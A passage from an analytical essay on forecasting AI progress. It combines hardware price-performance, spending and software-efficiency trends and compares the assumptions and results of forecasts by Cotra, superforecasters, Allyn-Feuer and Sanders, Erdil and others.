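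The timing in the new-hardware case is optimistic, since past hardware changes took about thirteen years to go from demonstration to wide use. The case also depends on either much cheaper electricity or something other than today's transistors, since by Ho and colleagues' figures, the H100's cost of computation could otherwise fall only about 2,300-fold.

The spending path is also generous, rising from a $500 million run to a $75 billion run in 2030. If the fast growth in spending ended in 2028 instead, all three totals would be 11 times smaller.

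These rates are all likely to change. If price-performance grew at its 2015–2022 rate of 21% a year for half the period, the steady total would fall by a factor of about 3.5.

### If software depends on computation

Multiplying the factors treats them as independent, but slower growth in computation would probably slow software too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model an extreme version of this link. They forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that AI agents complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Their model starts by relating the time horizon to effective compute:

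**time horizon = F(software efficiency × training compute)**

The model initially leaves the function F unspecified. For software, it uses the standard economic equation of research, with compute for experiments as the only research effort. The logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency eventually settles at r times that of compute for experiments, where r is the returns parameter. If compute for training and experiments grows half as fast, software eventually improves half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues infer that F is a power law because the time horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates. The growth rate of the time horizon would therefore also halve.

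This link would greatly reduce growth in the fast-software case. Training compute grows 4.8-fold a year until 2030 and 1.44-fold a year afterwards, so its logarithmic growth rate falls by 77%. If compute for experiments slowed by the same proportion, software growth would drop from 3-fold to 1.29-fold a year, almost the same rate as in the steady case. Effective compute would then grow about 8 × 10⁸-fold by 2046 instead of 6 × 10¹⁴-fold.

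A new kind of hardware would then matter much more, because cheaper computation would also speed up software progress. After 2036, software efficiency would grow about 1.7-fold a year, and the new hardware would multiply the 2046 total by about 620 instead of 44. The multiplier would be larger still if software progress depended more on computation.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on different sizes of two open model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms, so a power law between time horizon and compute should appear as a straight line on logarithmic scales. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points. The line flattened for the largest models, though less after a correction for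 how well each model's size matched its training data.

The experiment supports the power law but doesn't test the link between software progress and computation. Whitfill and colleagues assume that chips, not researchers, limit this progress, so their model rules out a software explosion from the start. They also assume that software growth adjusts immediately, whereas a real slowdown would take time to show.

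Under OpenAI's spending plans, the growth of compute slows from about 2028. The model then predicts that agents will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. The delay for an 80% success rate is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

### From effective compute to abilities

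Even if the total for 2046 were correct, we could not tell from it what the systems could do. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Suppose that over the same period training compute grew fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, so effective compute grew 15-fold a year. If the relation between effective compute and the time horizon stayed the same until 2046, the steady case's growth would make the time horizon about 2,000 times longer.

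If software efficiency grew only 30% a year in the same period, effective compute grew 6.5-fold a year. Progress was the same, so each doubling of effective compute achieved more, and the steady case would make the time horizon about 60,000 times longer. This figure differs from the previous one only because it assumes a different rate of past software progress, which is uncertain. Both figures extrapolate six years of results on software tasks far beyond anything measured.

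### What earlier forecasts assumed

Early forecasters used computing trends to estimate when a computer would match the human brain. Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, instead estimated when a developer could afford to train such a system. Her "biological anchors" report estimated how much compute the training would need with 2020 methods, mainly by comparison with brains and evolution. She then forecast how spending, computing prices and software would change. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy profoundly, was 2050.

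*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists the rates Cotra expected from 2025. Spending and computation per dollar would each double every two and a half years, and the compute needed for a given result would halve every 2 to 3.5 years. Over twenty years, these rates give a combined increase of 3 million to 70 million times. The steady case falls within that range, but far more of its spending growth comes before 2030.

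Cotra's forecast was wrong mostly because it underestimated software progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes John Crox's comparison of her assumptions, and those in Tom Davidson's 2023 model, with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, not the expected 3.6-fold. Software efficiency tripled each year instead of growing by the expected 30%. That difference accounts for about three quarters of the gap in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close.

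She had started from Hernandez and Brown's work on AlexNet, which implies a gain of 68% a year. She lowered the rate because researchers can tune their methods for a known test but not for a system nobody has built. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Davidson's model added the effects of automated research, and its median was 2043. Crox found that it gives 2030 with Epoch AI's growth rates.

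That correction assumes the threefold rate will last. Astral Codex Ten attributes the faster progress to leading models having tasks that are harder than AlexNet's and leave more room for improvement. If the faster progress came largely from training runs getting larger, Cotra's 30% was too low for the early 2020s but may be about right once spending levels off.

The forecasters in Hadshar's comparison made a different mistake by underestimating spending. In a 2022 tournament, about thirty "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. With this and their other answers, Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090. Their spending forecast had the largest effect on that result. They expected the largest run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but costs had passed that by mid-2023.

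### Two cases for slow progress

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiply the probabilities of ten necessary steps, including cheap robots, enough chip factories and no disruptive war, and get 0.4%. Their standard is demanding, since AI must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below the cost of human labor.

They estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, which would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour to run on 2023 hardware. They say that price has to fall at least 100,000-fold to bring all costs, including robots, to about $25 an hour. They expect better chips to contribute a factor of 10 to 100. They get the middle of that range by extending recent progress, about 27% a year, for fifteen years, which gives a 38-fold improvement and leaves five years to build factories. The other factor of 1,000 to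 10,000 would have to come from AI that needs less computation than a brain.

Their 27% comes mainly from comparing Nvidia's A100 and H100 systems at launch prices. They expected transistor density and clock speed to improve more slowly, and were less sure about chip design. Epoch AI's 49% a year since 2023 isn't directly comparable, because it averages over what buyers bought and adjusts for shorter number formats. Even that rate would give only about a 400-fold improvement in fifteen years, far short of 100,000-fold.

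Faster chips would also change their final estimate very little. They give the fall in cost a 16% chance, and if it were certain, their overall probability would rise only to 2.5%. Their forecast depends at least as much on the other nine steps and on the assumption that all ten are necessary.

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, considers an easier goal, the automation of all remote work. His median estimate is about twenty years, with a 30% chance within ten. He estimates the brain's computation at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times less than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do. This difference is as large as the entire fall in cost that they consider necessary.

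Erdil expects AI to need at least as much computation as the people it replaces. He calculates that if GPU price-performance keeps improving at its present rate, $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains by 2045. Starting from the H100, that implies price-performance growth of roughly 24% to 30% a year, depending on how long and how heavily the chips are used. Price-performance has recently improved faster than that. The total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown even faster, about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, starting from Erdil's figure for Nvidia's chips at the end of 2024, it would match the computing power of all human brains around 2031, but only if spending kept rising rapidly.

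Erdil thinks the growth of Nvidia's revenue will slow before it reaches $20 trillion, his estimate of what the world pays for remote work. If the exponential growth continued, revenue would get there in seven or eight years, but fast-growing industries usually slow down. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it doubled at most twice in the next 25 years. AI developers' growth hasn't slowed yet. In early 2025 Erdil put the whole industry's revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars a year, and a year later Anthropic and OpenAI alone were earning a combined total of more than $70 billion on an annual basis.

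Erdil argues that the most important software innovations require large experiments to discover and work only at large scale. He sees about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithmic progress becomes ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles. He thinks a broader acceleration is more plausible, in which AI first automates much of the economy and the extra output pays for more chips.

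The table converts the published assumptions to yearly rates.

| Forecast | Computation per dollar | Software efficiency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 32% | 22–41% | Transformative AI by 2050 (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 18%, at retail prices | 54%, for image recognition | About 2090 in Cotra's model |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 27% | No yearly rate | 0.4% chance by 2043 |
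| Erdil | About 24–30% | No yearly rate; depends on scale | Remote work automated by about 2045 (median) |
| Measured since | 49% since 2023 | 30–57% in small models; about threefold in leading ones | |

All four forecasts assumed that chips would improve more slowly than they have recently, but three years of data can't show that this assumption is wrong over twenty years. The evidence that the forecasts underestimated spending and software is stronger for the 2020s than for the 2030s.

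### Early progress or twenty years of it

Forecasters have mostly moved their dates earlier. In *AI Timelines* (2023), Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil gave medians of 13, 4 and 40 years for when AI could do 99% of remote jobs. Erdil later gave a median of twenty years for a similar milestone. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra wrote that her January 2026 forecasts about AI's software engineering already seemed "much too conservative".

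Some 2026 forecasts put a major change within the next few years. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. With an automated coder, an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, one researcher puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%.

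These views come from a few people who follow the same evidence, much of it from METR's tests, so their agreement is less significant than it seems. Their views also concern programming and AI research, where developers can often check results automatically. A company could automate its programming in 2028 and still need many years to build chips or to make AI reliable at other work.

Cotra's 2022 revision allows for both rapid progress soon and a long wait for transformative AI. She gave it a 35% chance of arriving by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The probability rises by nearly four percentage points a year in the late 2030s but only one a year in the 2040s. She reasoned that the rapid growth in spending would end if it hadn't produced transformative AI by then. One reader replied that such a steep drop makes sense only if we know when spending will slow.

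The projections have the same shape for the same reason, but their early part is far from certain. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow or level off by 2030, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically.
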